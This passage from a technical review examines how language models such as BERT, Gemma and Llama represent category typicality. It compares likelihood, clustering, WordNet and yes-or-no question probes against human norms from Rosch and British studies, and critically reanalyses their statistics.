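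With only 10 or 11 categories, some differences between probes could be due to chance. One way to check is to take the difference between two probes' results in each category, then divide the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of categories. This gives the standard error of the average difference. The average difference should be at least about twice its standard error before one relies on it.

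| Comparison | Norms | Average difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-MPro minus Misra and colleagues' method | Younger British | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| BERT-MPro minus BERT-Avg | Younger British | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| BERT-MPro minus Misra and colleagues' method | Rosch | −0.01 | 0.06 |

BERT-MPro's advantage over the older method on the British norms is therefore well supported, and it appeared in nine of the 11 categories. The advantage of clustering over plain averaging is less certain. The two leading probes are tied on Rosch's ratings.

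Renner and colleagues conclude that BERT predicts human typicality rankings more reliably than earlier work had found. This is true for the British norms but not for Rosch's ratings, which Misra and colleagues had used to reach their pessimistic conclusion. No new probe of BERT did better than theirs on those ratings.

### Why the American ratings give a different order

The two sources cover partly different categories. Restricting the comparison to the seven categories they share makes the contrast sharper.

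| Method | Younger British, seven categories | Rosch, seven categories |
|---|---|---|
| Misra and colleagues' method | 0.348 | 0.385 |
| BERT-MLM-Taxo | 0.375 | 0.296 |
| BERT-Avg | 0.417 | 0.298 |
| BERT-MPro | 0.491 | 0.329 |

The older method scores about the same on both sets of norms, while the new probes do much worse on Rosch's. BERT-MPro nearly matched the older method in the full comparison only because of toys and weapons, two categories that the British norms lack.

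Renner and colleagues attribute the change to Rosch's participants having rated sentences such as "A robin is a bird", which would favor a probe that uses the same sentences. The participants did not rate such sentences. If they had, BERT-MLM-Taxo should also have scored higher on Rosch's ratings, since it uses those sentences too, but its score fell from 0.396 to 0.303.

Word frequency is a likelier explanation. BERT-MLM-Taxo favors common exemplars, which Misra and colleagues' method largely avoids doing, and frequency alone correlates at 0.323 with the younger British norms but only 0.059 with Rosch's. Renner and colleagues note this difference and cite a 1976 study by Carolyn Mervis, Jack Catlin and Rosch that also found no correlation between Rosch's ratings and word frequency.

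A partial correlation shows how large this effect could be. It estimates how well a probe would agree with people if frequency were held constant:

r(probe, people | frequency) = (r(probe, people) − r(probe, frequency) × r(people, frequency)) / √((1 − r(probe, frequency)²) × (1 − r(people, frequency)²))

If the scores from BERT-MLM-Taxo had a correlation of 0.5 with frequency (an invented figure), their agreement with the younger British adults' ratings would fall from 0.396 to about 0.29. Their agreement with Rosch's ratings would barely change, from 0.303 to about 0.32, so the gap between the two norms would disappear. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over categories, but it shows that a moderate bias toward common words is enough to explain this probe's results.

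The higher British score is not necessarily spurious, because those raters may have relied partly on familiarity. If so, the score would be weaker evidence that BERT represents what robins and other birds have in common.

Frequency is a less convincing explanation for BERT-Avg and BERT-MPro. Both used up to 300 sentences for each word, common or rare, so frequency could affect them only through how BERT represents rarer words. The choice of exemplars may matter more. For furniture, BERT-MPro scored 0.657 on the younger British norms and 0.235 on Rosch's American norms, although the two groups agreed fairly well (0.762) on the 20 items both rated. The British list has 39 items and Rosch's has 45, so many of the words behind the two scores were different. Scoring every probe on only the shared exemplars would separate the effect of the word lists from that of the raters.

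### A measure without a language model

Renner and colleagues also predicted typicality from WordNet, a hand-built database that arranges noun senses in a hierarchy, with "robin" some way below "bird" and "bird" below "vertebrate". The simplest measure counts the links between an exemplar and its category, so exemplars at the same distance get the same score.

A finer measure uses information content, which is higher for more specific senses. Renner, Denis and Gilleron (2023), in *WordNet Is All You Need*, a follow-up on a related task, give the formula. The information content of a sense s is

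IC(s) = −log p(s),

where p(s) is the share of all counted word occurrences that belong to s or to anything below it in the hierarchy. If a word has several senses, they divide its count equally among them. The similarity of an exemplar e and a category c, a measure that Dekang Lin proposed in 1998, is

sim(e, c) = 2 × IC(lowest shared ancestor) / (IC(e) + IC(c)).

Suppose "bird" and everything below it account for one in 100 occurrences, so its IC is 2 with base-10 logarithms. "Vertebrate" accounts for one in ten, so its IC is 1. All the figures in this example are invented.

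| Exemplar | IC of exemplar | Lowest shared ancestor with "bird" | IC of ancestor | Similarity to "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 3 | bird | 2 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| kea | 5 | bird | 2 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| bat | 3 | vertebrate | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

For a true member of the category, the lowest shared ancestor is the category itself, so only the exemplar's information content varies. The robin scores higher than the kea only because people write about robins more often. The bat is as common as the robin here but scores half as much, because WordNet doesn't place bats under birds. The measure therefore contains no information about typicality beyond frequency and category membership.

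With this measure, WordNet's agreement with people was 0.467 for the younger adults, 0.456 for the older adults and 0.448 for Rosch's ratings. It matched BERT-MPro on the British norms and exceeded every BERT probe on Rosch's ratings. Counting links gave only 0.213, 0.136 and 0.295, respectively.

The results by category fit this reading of the formula. Nearly everything on a list of birds is a bird, so for that category the measure is little more than frequency. Its correlation for birds was 0.391 with the younger British ratings but −0.014 with Rosch's, and frequency alone showed a similar contrast. For furniture, its correlation with Rosch's ratings was 0.658. Her list includes clocks and vases, which her students rated as poor examples and which WordNet does not count as furniture. Much of the measure's success on her ratings probably comes from separating clear members from doubtful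 ones. A measure can therefore score 0.45 on typicality with little sensitivity to differences among true members, which also makes a similar score for BERT harder to interpret.

### Does ambiguity explain the gain from clustering?

Renner and colleagues credit the success of BERT-MPro to disambiguation. If they are right, clustering should help most where words have the most senses.

They tested this by counting the WordNet senses of each category word. The table compares these counts with the change in correlation from BERT-Avg to BERT-MPro. The last column shows how the WordNet measure's correlation changes when it uses the closest pair of senses instead of averaging over all pairs.

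| Category | Senses of category word | BERT, younger British | BERT, older British | BERT, Rosch | WordNet, younger British |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8 | +0.206 | +0.061 | +0.046 | +0.155 |
| Birds | 6 | +0.021 | +0.006 | −0.034 | +0.362 |
| Fruits | 5 | +0.096 | +0.095 | +0.186 | +0.409 |
| Clothes | 4 | −0.009 | +0.045 | +0.183 | +0.397 |
| Flowers | 4 | +0.055 | +0.100 | – | +0.028 |
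| Vehicles | 4 | +0.095 | +0.050 | −0.092 | +0.222 |
| Insects | 2 | −0.071 | +0.030 | – | +0.432 |
| Vegetables | 2 | +0.078 | +0.085 | +0.015 | +0.317 |
| Animals | 1 | +0.096 | +0.119 | – | +0.517 |
| Furniture | 1 | +0.028 | +0.004 | −0.085 | +0.165 |
| Instruments | 1 | −0.099 | −0.084 | – | +0.456 |

For the younger adults, tools, the category with the most ambiguous name, gained the most, and instruments, whose name has one listed sense, lost the most. Renner and colleagues write that six of the eight categories with ambiguous names gained more than average, but their figures show five: tools, fruits, flowers, vehicles and vegetables. The sixth category with an above-average gain was animals, whose name has one sense in their count.

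Across the 11 categories, the number of senses has a rank correlation of about 0.38 with the gain for the younger adults, which falls to about 0.17 if tools are left out. With so few categories, a correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be unlikely by chance. The sense counts are also debatable. A count of one for instruments fits "musical instrument", but "instrument" alone can also mean a gauge or a legal document.

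The older adults' ratings provide a better test of disambiguation because they cover the same tools as the younger adults' ratings. BERT's vectors for those words were also the same, so the words were equally ambiguous for both groups. Yet clustering raised the correlation for tools by only 0.061 with the older adults' ratings, compared with 0.206 with the younger adults' ratings. Most of the gain that looked like the best evidence for disambiguation therefore depends on who gave the ratings.

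For the WordNet measure, choosing the closest senses helped in every category, but the gain showed no matching trend. It was largest for animals and below average for tools, and its rank correlation with the number of senses was about −0.44. One reason may be that the exemplars are ambiguous too, with about three senses each for animals. Averaging over all pairs of senses is also a poor baseline, because it lowers the score of any exemplar with many unrelated senses, and common words tend to have more senses. This would be especially harmful on the British norms, where common words get better ratings. Choosing the closest pair did help more on those norms (by 0.315 for the younger adults) than on Rosch's (by 0.130).

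A larger data set gives clearer evidence that disambiguation helps WordNet. In their follow-up, Renner and colleagues used HyperLex, a set of 2,616 word pairs for which people had answered the question "To what degree is X a type of Y?" They added a term to the similarity measure that raises the score when X is more specific than Y. Disambiguating the words by choosing their closest senses raised the correlation with human ratings by about 0.24 for pairs with up to 11 senses in total and by 0.38 for pairs with 12 or more.

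This makes it plausible that people pick out compatible senses when they judge a pair of words, but it doesn't show that BERT-MPro improves on BERT-Avg for that reason. The two probes also use different layers (10 and 1), and using only the closest pair of clusters can leave out distracting uses of a word even if it has only one sense. To isolate the effect of ambiguity, one could compare the probes on exemplars with a single sense. If clustering helped those just as much, disambiguation could not be the main cause.

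### Combining BERT with WordNet

BERT-MPro and the WordNet measure match the younger British adults' ratings about equally well, but they rank the exemplars differently. Their average correlation with each other is 0.424, ranging from 0.274 for tools to 0.570 for clothes. Renner and colleagues therefore combined them by rescaling both sets of scores within each category to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adding them.

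The combined score correlated at 0.547 with the younger adults' ratings, 0.531 with the older adults' and 0.528 with Rosch's, higher than any single method on all three norms. For the younger adults, it did better than both of its parts in eight of the 11 categories. Swallow, for example, ranked 5th among birds by WordNet and 22nd by BERT-MPro, but 11th by both the combined score and the human ratings. Combining didn't help with owl, which ranked 15th by WordNet, 5th by BERT-MPro and 4th by the combined score, but 12th in the human ratings.

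Renner and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the two sources contain complementary information. An improvement of about this size follows from the correlations alone. If two standardized scores have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the human ratings and r₁₂ with each other, their sum has a correlation of

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 × (1 + r₁₂)).

Two measures that correlate with the human ratings at 0.473 and 0.467, and with each other at 0.424, should correlate with the ratings at about 0.56 when added together, close to the observed 0.547. Any two measures with these correlations would produce roughly the same gain, even if both captured the same knowledge with different errors. Adding them would cancel some of the errors, as averaging many people's ratings does.

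The two measures also share something besides typicality. If each reflected only human typicality and its own unrelated errors, their correlation would be about 0.473 × 0.467, or 0.22, but it is almost twice that. Frequency is an obvious candidate, since it is built into the WordNet measure and may affect BERT's vectors.

The combined score of 0.547 also depends on WordNet, which people built by hand, so it isn't evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. The improvement doesn't show that BERT lacks the information WordNet adds, because another probe might recover it from BERT. One could test this by combining BERT-MPro with another BERT probe, such as BERT-MLM-Taxo. If that raised the correlation as much, BERT would not be missing what WordNet contributes.

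Renner and colleagues tested KnowBERT, a version of BERT with WordNet built in. The BERT-MPro probe scored 0.446 with KnowBERT, lower than its 0.473 with ordinary BERT. The experiment doesn't show whether the added knowledge lacked what matters for typicality or the probe failed to recover it.

### Layers, ceilings and other models

Choosing the best layer on the test norms gave BERT-Avg, BERT-MPro and BERT-SentEmb a slight advantage over the likelihood probes, which involved no choice of layer. Even so, BERT-MPro only tied with Misra and colleagues' method on Rosch's ratings. Layer 10 fits Chronis and Erk's results for word similarity, so the choice was not arbitrary. Choosing the layer on the British norms and testing it on Rosch's ratings would remove the advantage there.

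Whether 0.547 is close to the best possible result depends on the standard. Renner and colleagues describe the combined score as closing the gap with their figure for human performance, 0.574. But the agreement of 0.857 between the two British groups is a more suitable standard for predicting the younger adults' ratings, and for Rosch's ratings, the agreement within her own sample (at least 0.97) is far above the combined score of 0.528. The 0.574 figure suits the narrower question of whether a model predicts one group's ratings as well as a group of another age, country and decade would. The combined score does well by that standard, but each group's ratings still contain a great deal that neither BERT-MPro nor WordNet predicts.

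These results all come from one small BERT model that converts its input to lowercase, so it can't use the capital letter to tell Apple the company from the fruit. Renner and colleagues suspect this made little difference, since the surrounding words usually make the meaning clear. A larger concern is that the best probe for BERT may not be the best one for other models. The follow-up study tried several probes and models on HyperLex, and the best result from a language model, 0.425, came from Misra and colleagues' method with the largest GPT-2, even though that method had the lowest score of the six on the British norms. The WordNet method reached 0.744, and human raters agreed with each other at 0.854. HyperLex tests membership as well as typicality, though, because many of its pairs, such as "noun" and "adjective", aren't an exemplar and its category.

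Results also vary between categories in models other than BERT. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) used one kind of likelihood probe on populations derived from several models. Nearly all categories showed a significant correlation between probability and typicality, but its strength depended heavily on the category. The correlation was not significant for tools in DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 or the standard RoBERTa, or for vegetables in DistilBERT. Tools and vegetables were also among the weakest categories for BERT on Rosch's ratings. An average over ten categories can therefore change noticeably with the choice of categories, even when the probe and the model stay the same.

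Renner and colleagues tested only English. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) covers Italian and uses a likelihood probe on narrower categories. These are 187 everyday concepts, and the exemplars of each are particular kinds of that thing. For each concept, the test compared two sentences of the form "X is a type of Y", one with the exemplar people thought of most readily and one with the exemplar they thought of least readily. The models were less likely to favor the readily named exemplar when people had produced more exemplars for the concept, probably because exemplars in a large category differ less clearly from one another. The English norms have at least 29 exemplars per category, while the largest group in the Italian study was defined as "more than 10", so the length of the lists may explain part of the difficulty for any probe.

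## Asking the model a direct question

A researcher can also ask a model "Is a poodle a mammal?" instead of measuring the probability it assigns to "mammal" after "A poodle is a kind of". That probability comes directly from the model's prediction of text. Answering the question also requires the model to interpret the question and express what it has learned about poodles as "Yes" or "No". Questions about language itself, such as which word is likely to come next or whether a sentence is grammatical, are called metalinguistic prompts.

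Scoring is similar in both cases, because researchers usually compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" right after the question. Questions have become more common as companies have added instruction training, which trains models further on requests and good responses to them. With many commercial models, researchers can only use questions, because the companies withhold the probabilities.

### Asking compared with measuring

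*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two approaches on four tasks. In the first, the model predicted the last word of 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news texts. In the second, it chose between a plausible and an implausible ending, such as "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". The other two tasks used 735 pairs of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. In one, the model judged each sentence separately, and in the other, it saw both and chose the better one.

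The researchers measured the probabilities directly and also tried three kinds of prompt. The simplest put a question just before the text, the second was worded as an instruction to a writing assistant, and the most complex put the question after the text. If a model's answers perfectly matched its predictions, it would give "wings" the same probability after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" as after a question about how that sentence continues.

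None of the six models did this. They were three sizes of Flan-T5, an instruction-trained Google model, and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation. Direct probabilities gave the best results in nearly every comparison. Questions that presented both sentences worked better than questions about a single sentence. The item-by-item correlation between answers and direct probabilities generally fell as the task moved away from predicting the next word and as the prompt became more complex.

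Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. They tried only a few wordings and gave no worked examples in the prompts, so better questions might have narrowed the difference. In a small test in Mandarin, GPT-3.5 chose the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time when asked, but only 60% of the time when they compared the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. They suspect that a model built mainly for English is poor at scoring a Chinese sentence without context, and that the Chinese text of the question helped.

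### Task demands

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow the idea of task demands from research on children. A task demand is anything that makes a test harder without being part of the ability under test. For example, infants of six to nine months look at an object when someone names it, long before they can say the name.

They tested 13 models without instruction training, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. One comparison was between asking and measuring probabilities, as in Hu and Levy's work. The other was between producing an answer freely and choosing from a fixed set. Except on the word-prediction task, they measured the difference in log-odds:

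demand gap = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b)),

where a is accuracy on the easier format and b is accuracy on the harder one. With accuracies of 90% and 80%, the gap is 2.20 − 1.39, or 0.81.

The gap shrank significantly with model size in three of the four areas tested. The exception was a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The easier format also revealed abilities earlier in training in a model with 7 billion parameters, which was tested at ten points. The Pythia models didn't fit the pattern, because they scored close to chance at every size when asked which of two sentences was grammatical.

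Direct questions and sentence completions make different demands on a model. To answer "Is a poodle a mammal?", the model has to handle a question, but it only has to judge an answer it is given. "A poodle is a kind of" is closer to ordinary text, but "mammal" has to compete with "dog" and every other possible continuation. It is therefore not obvious in advance which probe is weaker.

### Do answers report the model's own probabilities?

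*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether a model's answers to direct questions draw on the same knowledge as its predictions. The study used 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and tasks on grammar and word prediction.

A model's answers may agree with its probabilities simply because both are usually right. Song and colleagues therefore also compared each model's answers with the probabilities of other models, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. If a model had special access to its own predictions, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-twin's, but the researchers found no such advantage.

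The two methods also agreed less than their accuracy suggests. Both were accurate on the grammar task, but their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only about 0.25. If each method were right on 90% of the pairs, they would agree on 82% by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise this to 86.5%. Of the pairs that one method got wrong, the other would then get only about a third wrong.

*Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models can predict their own behavior better than other models can. But those models were trained for that task, and even they had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway their answers. Song and colleagues did not train their models this way, so the two results are compatible. A "Yes" about poodles is therefore best treated as a second measurement of what the model has learned, with its own errors.

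### Poodles and olives

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, applied both methods to category membership. They call the model a generator when it completes a sentence and a validator when it judges a proposed answer. For poodles and mammals, the two scores are

generator log-odds = log( p(mammal) / (1 − p(mammal)) ), after "Complete the sentence: poodles are a kind of",

validator log-odds = log( p(Yes) / p(No) ), after "Do you think poodles are mammals?"

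The validator score adds up the probabilities of different spellings of "Yes", and does the same for "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2, the log-odds are log 4, or about 1.39.

The main model was Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters and no instruction training. When asked whether poodles are mammals, it favored "Yes". But "mammal" was a fairly unlikely completion for poodles, and the pair ranked 554th among all the examples by generator score. For olives, "fruit" was the most likely completion, yet the model favored "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

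Rodriguez and colleagues measured agreement over all 1,000 test pairs with Pearson's correlation, which compares the values of two scores and not just their order. The table shows the results for four pairs of prompts, where X is the exemplar and Y the category.

| Completion | Question | All pairs | True pairs | False pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the sentence: X are a kind of | Do you think X are Y? | 0.764 | 0.548 | 0.451 |
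| X are a kind of | Is it the case that X are Y? | 0.780 | 0.519 | 0.507 |
| I love X and other | In your view, are X Y? | 0.684 | 0.228 | 0.359 |
| A remark about what a teacher used to say | Deep down in your bones, do you believe that X are a Y? | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.210 |

The correlation over all pairs overstates how closely the two scores agree. Suppose that on both scores true pairs average 1 and false pairs −1, with a standard deviation of 0.56 around each average, and that the scores are otherwise unrelated. The correlation over all pairs would still be 0.76, because both scores separate true pairs from false ones. Typicality concerns differences among true members, so the correlation for true pairs, 0.548, is more relevant. It falls to about 0.2 with odder wording.

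The question separated true from false pairs very well, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.970. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, and chance is 0.5. For the completion, Rodriguez and colleagues counted a pair as accepted if the category was among the 100 most likely next tokens, which classified 83.7% of pairs correctly. If the scores followed normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.970 would correspond to about 91% accuracy at the best cutoff.

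The direct question therefore seems to have recovered more than the completion, even in a small model without instruction training. However, the question prompt had the advantage of four worked examples, one of which was that robins are birds, while the completion prompt had none. The cutoff of 100 also may not have been the best one.

Counting "Yes" answers can be misleading. When Rodriguez and colleagues asked each model about its own top completion, Gemma-2-2B answered "Yes" 92.7% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B only 5.0%. Yet Llama's two scores had a slightly higher correlation over all pairs than Gemma's (0.785), and the relative strength of its "Yes" still distinguished true pairs from false ones, with an AUC of 0.959. Llama may have answered "Yes" so rarely because it leaned toward "No" in general, or because its top completions were often not categories.

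### Why agreement is not accuracy

RankAlign is also the name of a training method that makes the two scores agree. It takes two pairs whose generator scores clearly differ and trains the model to give "Yes" a higher probability for the pair with the higher generator score. In its simplest form, the loss is

loss = −log( p(Yes | higher pair) / (p(Yes | higher pair) + p(Yes | lower pair)) ).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 for the pair the generator ranks higher and 0.8 for the one it ranks lower, the higher-ranked pair's fraction of the total is 0.43. Training raises this fraction by changing the answers, whether or not the generator's order was right. This would make "Yes" more likely for olives and fruit, which is botanically correct, but less likely for poodles and mammals relative to pairs with more probable completions.

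Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the completions to follow the answers. The table shows both results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Training | Correlation, all pairs | AUC of the question | Completion, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.970 | 83.7 |
| Answers follow completions | 0.942 | 0.935 | 83.8 |
| Completions follow answers | 0.871 | 0.956 | 90.2 |

The first method brought the two scores closest together, but it made the answers worse because they now followed the less accurate score. The second method produced less agreement but much better completions. A model can become more consistent while its judgments about categories get worse, so consistency between two probes is weak evidence that either is right.

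### Rosch's categories as a yes-or-no test

Even a perfectly informed model should not rank answers in the same order on both scores, because it has to divide its completion probability among all the right answers. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out how the scores should be related. They imagine a speaker who never gives an answer it believes is wrong when asked for a right one, or an answer it believes is right when asked for a wrong one.

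Suppose this speaker is 98% sure that a kea is a bird. Because "kea" is a rare word, the speaker names it only once in 10,000 times when it would be a suitable answer. It says "kea" with probability 0.98 × 0.0001 when asked for a bird, and 0.02 × 0.0001 when asked for something that isn't a bird. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels out the word's rarity and leaves 0.98 / 0.02 = 49, the speaker's odds that a kea is a bird.

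The general formula has an extra factor for words that are more readily named as right answers than as wrong ones, or the reverse. Rodriguez and colleagues assume that this factor is close to 1, which they can't check directly. They also note that models have had little training in giving wrong answers on request, so the second probability may be unreliable.

The test used Rosch's ten categories, with the completion "An example of a bird is a" and the question "Is a robin a kind of bird?" The table gives scores averaged over the categories for Gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-trained model with 9 billion parameters.

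| Score | AUC | Correlation with the question's score |
|---|---|---|
| Completion, uncorrected | 0.669 | 0.315 |
| Completion, divided by the word's base rate | 0.777 | 0.500 |
| Completion, divided by its probability as a wrong answer | 0.812 | 0.480 |
| Yes-or-no question | 0.949 | – |

The better correction closed about half of the gap between the completion and the question, so word frequency, not missing knowledge, caused much of the completion's poor result. The newer Qwen-3.5-9B had a similar gap, with an AUC of 0.735 for the corrected completion and 0.956 for the question.

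Gemma was trained further, on categories other than Rosch's, to make the corrected completions follow the answers. This raised the completion's AUC on Rosch's categories to about 0.92, so the model had probably already learned most of these memberships, and the completion had failed to recover them.

The labels in this test are less certain than the scores suggest. Rodriguez and colleagues chose where membership ends in Rosch's lists, and justified their choice by noting that models answer the yes-or-no questions well. This reasoning is circular if the test is meant to show how good the questions are. They also took additional false examples from GPT-5, which may be easier to reject than Rosch's doubtful cases. The test treats all true members alike, so it doesn't show whether "Yes" is more probable for robins than for penguins.

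### Answering a question and using the answer

A yes-or-no test needs false pairs as well as true ones, and the proportion of each affects what counts as a good score. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) asked two small Qwen3 models 16,903 category questions, and the right answer was "Yes" for only 2,040 of them. A model that always answered "No" would be right 88% of the time. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which studies facts such as capital cities, therefore gives credit only for accuracy above what a model would get by always giving the more common answer.

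Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. They grouped each question whose correct answer was yes, such as "Is it true that a cat is an animal?", with four whose correct answer was no, about categories such as vehicles and fruit. A model had to get all five right, which random guessing would achieve about 3% of the time.

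Researchers compared seven language models with versions further trained on images. In most pairs, the two models did similarly well on direct questions about categories. The models then read a description of a scene and answered questions that used a broader word than the description did, such as "animal" for a dog. The versions trained on images usually did better on this test, although it contained no images.

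The models' internal vectors for the concepts were also very similar before and after the image training. Qin and colleagues conclude that the training mainly improved how the models use category knowledge, without changing the knowledge much. So a model that correctly answers "Is a cat an animal?" may not use that fact when another task requires it.

### Model size and instruction training

In Song and colleagues' grammar task, direct probabilities were more accurate than questions for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and less accurate for larger models. Pasternak (2026) found in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* that questions became more accurate at smaller sizes in newer models. He tested 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with between 0.6 billion and 35 billion parameters.

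The task was about emphasis. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak used 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals and italics. He compared the replies' probabilities with the answers to two kinds of question, one asking which reply was better and the other whether a single reply was acceptable.

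Direct probabilities were more accurate than chance in every model, and more accurate than both kinds of question in the smaller models. But in the Gemma 4 models with 12, 26 and 31 billion parameters, asking which reply was better was far more accurate than direct probabilities. In the 12 and 26 billion parameter models, this large advantage appeared with only one of two wordings. Asking about a single reply was generally less accurate, as Hu and Levy also found.

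Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasize words unless asked to, so both replies are improbable and their probabilities are hard to compare. A direct question avoids this problem because the text the model reads already contains the emphasis. To test this, he marked emphasis with random symbols, which models are even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but proportionally more for direct probabilities. He compares direct probabilities to producing language and questions to understanding it, and regards neither as the one true measure.

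The same explanation may apply to poodles, since people seldom write that they are a kind of mammal.

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all". It too found that questions scored higher than direct probabilities in nearly all models, with some small Flan-T5 models as exceptions. But it defined accuracy as the share of "true" responses, so a general tendency to answer "true" would raise the score.

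If a model has only a few billion parameters and no instruction training, a poor answer to a question without worked examples is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge, and direct probabilities are usually the better probe. Adding worked examples to the prompt can make the question a better probe, as Gemma-2-2B's AUC of 0.970 suggests. For recent models with instruction training and about 10 billion parameters or more, a question can be the stronger probe, especially if it offers two options to compare and people rarely write the corresponding sentence.

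The effects of model size and instruction training are hard to separate in these studies. Hu and Frank tested only models without instruction training, while Pasternak tested only models with it. Song and colleagues included both kinds, but the change they report at 70 billion parameters is for size alone. A cleaner test would ask each model the same category questions before and after instruction training, with the same worked examples both times.

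## Do current models represent typicality?

Two 2025 studies reached different conclusions about typicality in language models. Shani and colleagues compared vectors from more than 40 models with human norms and concluded that the models keep the boundaries of categories but lose most of the graded structure inside them. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate exemplars and found correlations with human norms of up to 0.74 (*Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*). The models and norms also differed, so the probe may not explain the whole gap. But several features of the vector probe could produce a low score even for a model that ranks birds by typicality much as people do.

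### Good clusters, weak typicality

Shani and colleagues used 1,049 items: 48 from Rosch's 1973 study, 552 from her 1975 norms and 449 from McCloskey and Glucksberg. They first tested whether the models' vectors group the items as people do. The k-means algorithm sorted the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, without using the category names. They then compared clusters and categories by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which in its usual form is

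AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (average entropy − expected MI).

MI measures how much information an item's cluster gives about its category. The expected MI is the value for random clusters of the same sizes, and the average entropy is the value for a perfect match. An AMI of 0 therefore means that the clusters match the categories no better than chance, and an AMI of 1 means that they match exactly.

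The average AMI was about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. The larger BERT, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which matched or beat models 100 times its size. But these averages are hard to check, because a separate table of static AMI scores by data set has no value above 0.29 and lists BERT's scores as 0.20, 0.27 and 0.16. The table also lists negative values for normalized mutual information, which can't be negative, so it probably contains errors.

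The typicality test correlated human ratings with the cosine between the static embeddings of an exemplar and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". The table shows the rank correlations for some of the models. For CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions, the test used only the text encoder.

| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
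| Word2Vec | 0.442 | 0.349 | 0.437 |
| GloVe | 0.315 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.527 | 0.315 | 0.286 |
| BERT, large | 0.378 | 0.275 | 0.250 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.148 | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.112 | 0.122 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.004 | 0.108 | 0.081 |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.005 | 0.038 | −0.029 |

The 0.38 that Shani and colleagues quote for BERT comes from the smallest data set, which has 48 items. On the other two, BERT scored 0.275 and 0.250. Most incremental models scored below 0.15.

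Some researchers suggest that masked models represent categories more as people do because their training favors good representations over text generation. RoBERTa, also a masked model, doesn't fit this explanation because it scored lower than all but one of the incremental models on the 1975 norms.

### Why the vector probe may be weak

Word2Vec has only static embeddings, so they contain everything it learned about a word. Llama's static embeddings are only the input to its later layers, so a low score for them is weak evidence that Llama as a whole represents typicality poorly.

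Splitting words into pieces makes the comparison even harder. Llama's tokenizer splits the items into 2.19 pieces on average, RoBERTa's into 2.30 and BERT's into 1.65. Shani and colleagues average the vectors of a word's pieces, so RoBERTa's vector for "ostrich" combines "ostr" and "ich", neither of which means much alone. They write that token counts don't correlate with their results, but the appendix they cite gives only the counts and the vocabulary overlap.

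As a rough check, we can average their scores on the 1975 norms within each of eight tokenizer groups. These averages have a rank correlation of about −0.4 with the number of pieces the tokenizer splits words into, or −0.9 without Mistral, the one clear exception. Eight groups are too few to show that splitting words lowers the score, but it remains a plausible cause.

Shani and colleagues also tried token vectors from later layers, using the template "This is a {word}." for both exemplars and category names. The template doesn't show which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended. With vectors from the layer that had given the best clusters, BERT's correlation on the 1975 norms fell from 0.275 to 0.148.

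From this they conclude that the layers that separate categories best are poor at preserving typicality. Their tables don't support this as a general rule. On the 1975 norms, 13 of the 24 incremental models with scores at both layers did better at the clustering layer than at the input layer, although most did worse on McCloskey and Glucksberg's data. All of these correlations are low, at 0.185 or less for the 1975 norms. But the best layer for clustering may not be the best for typicality, and results from two layers don't show how the others would do.

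The study describes its results as robust to the choice of template and to the method of combining word pieces. It tested this with eight templates, four methods and eight models, but reports only AMI for these tests. It therefore doesn't show whether another template, such as "One kind of {word} is", would have raised the typicality scores.

They also seem to have pooled the categories into one sample. On the 1975 norms, they mark correlations of 0.084 and above as significant and those of 0.082 and below as not significant, which is the cutoff for a sample of about 550 items. Pooling can hide the fact that a model ranks items correctly within each category. This mattered little for Word2Vec, whose correlation of 0.349 is close to the 0.338 that Renner and colleagues found by averaging over Rosch's categories. It could matter more for models that split many words into pieces.

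### Ambiguous words

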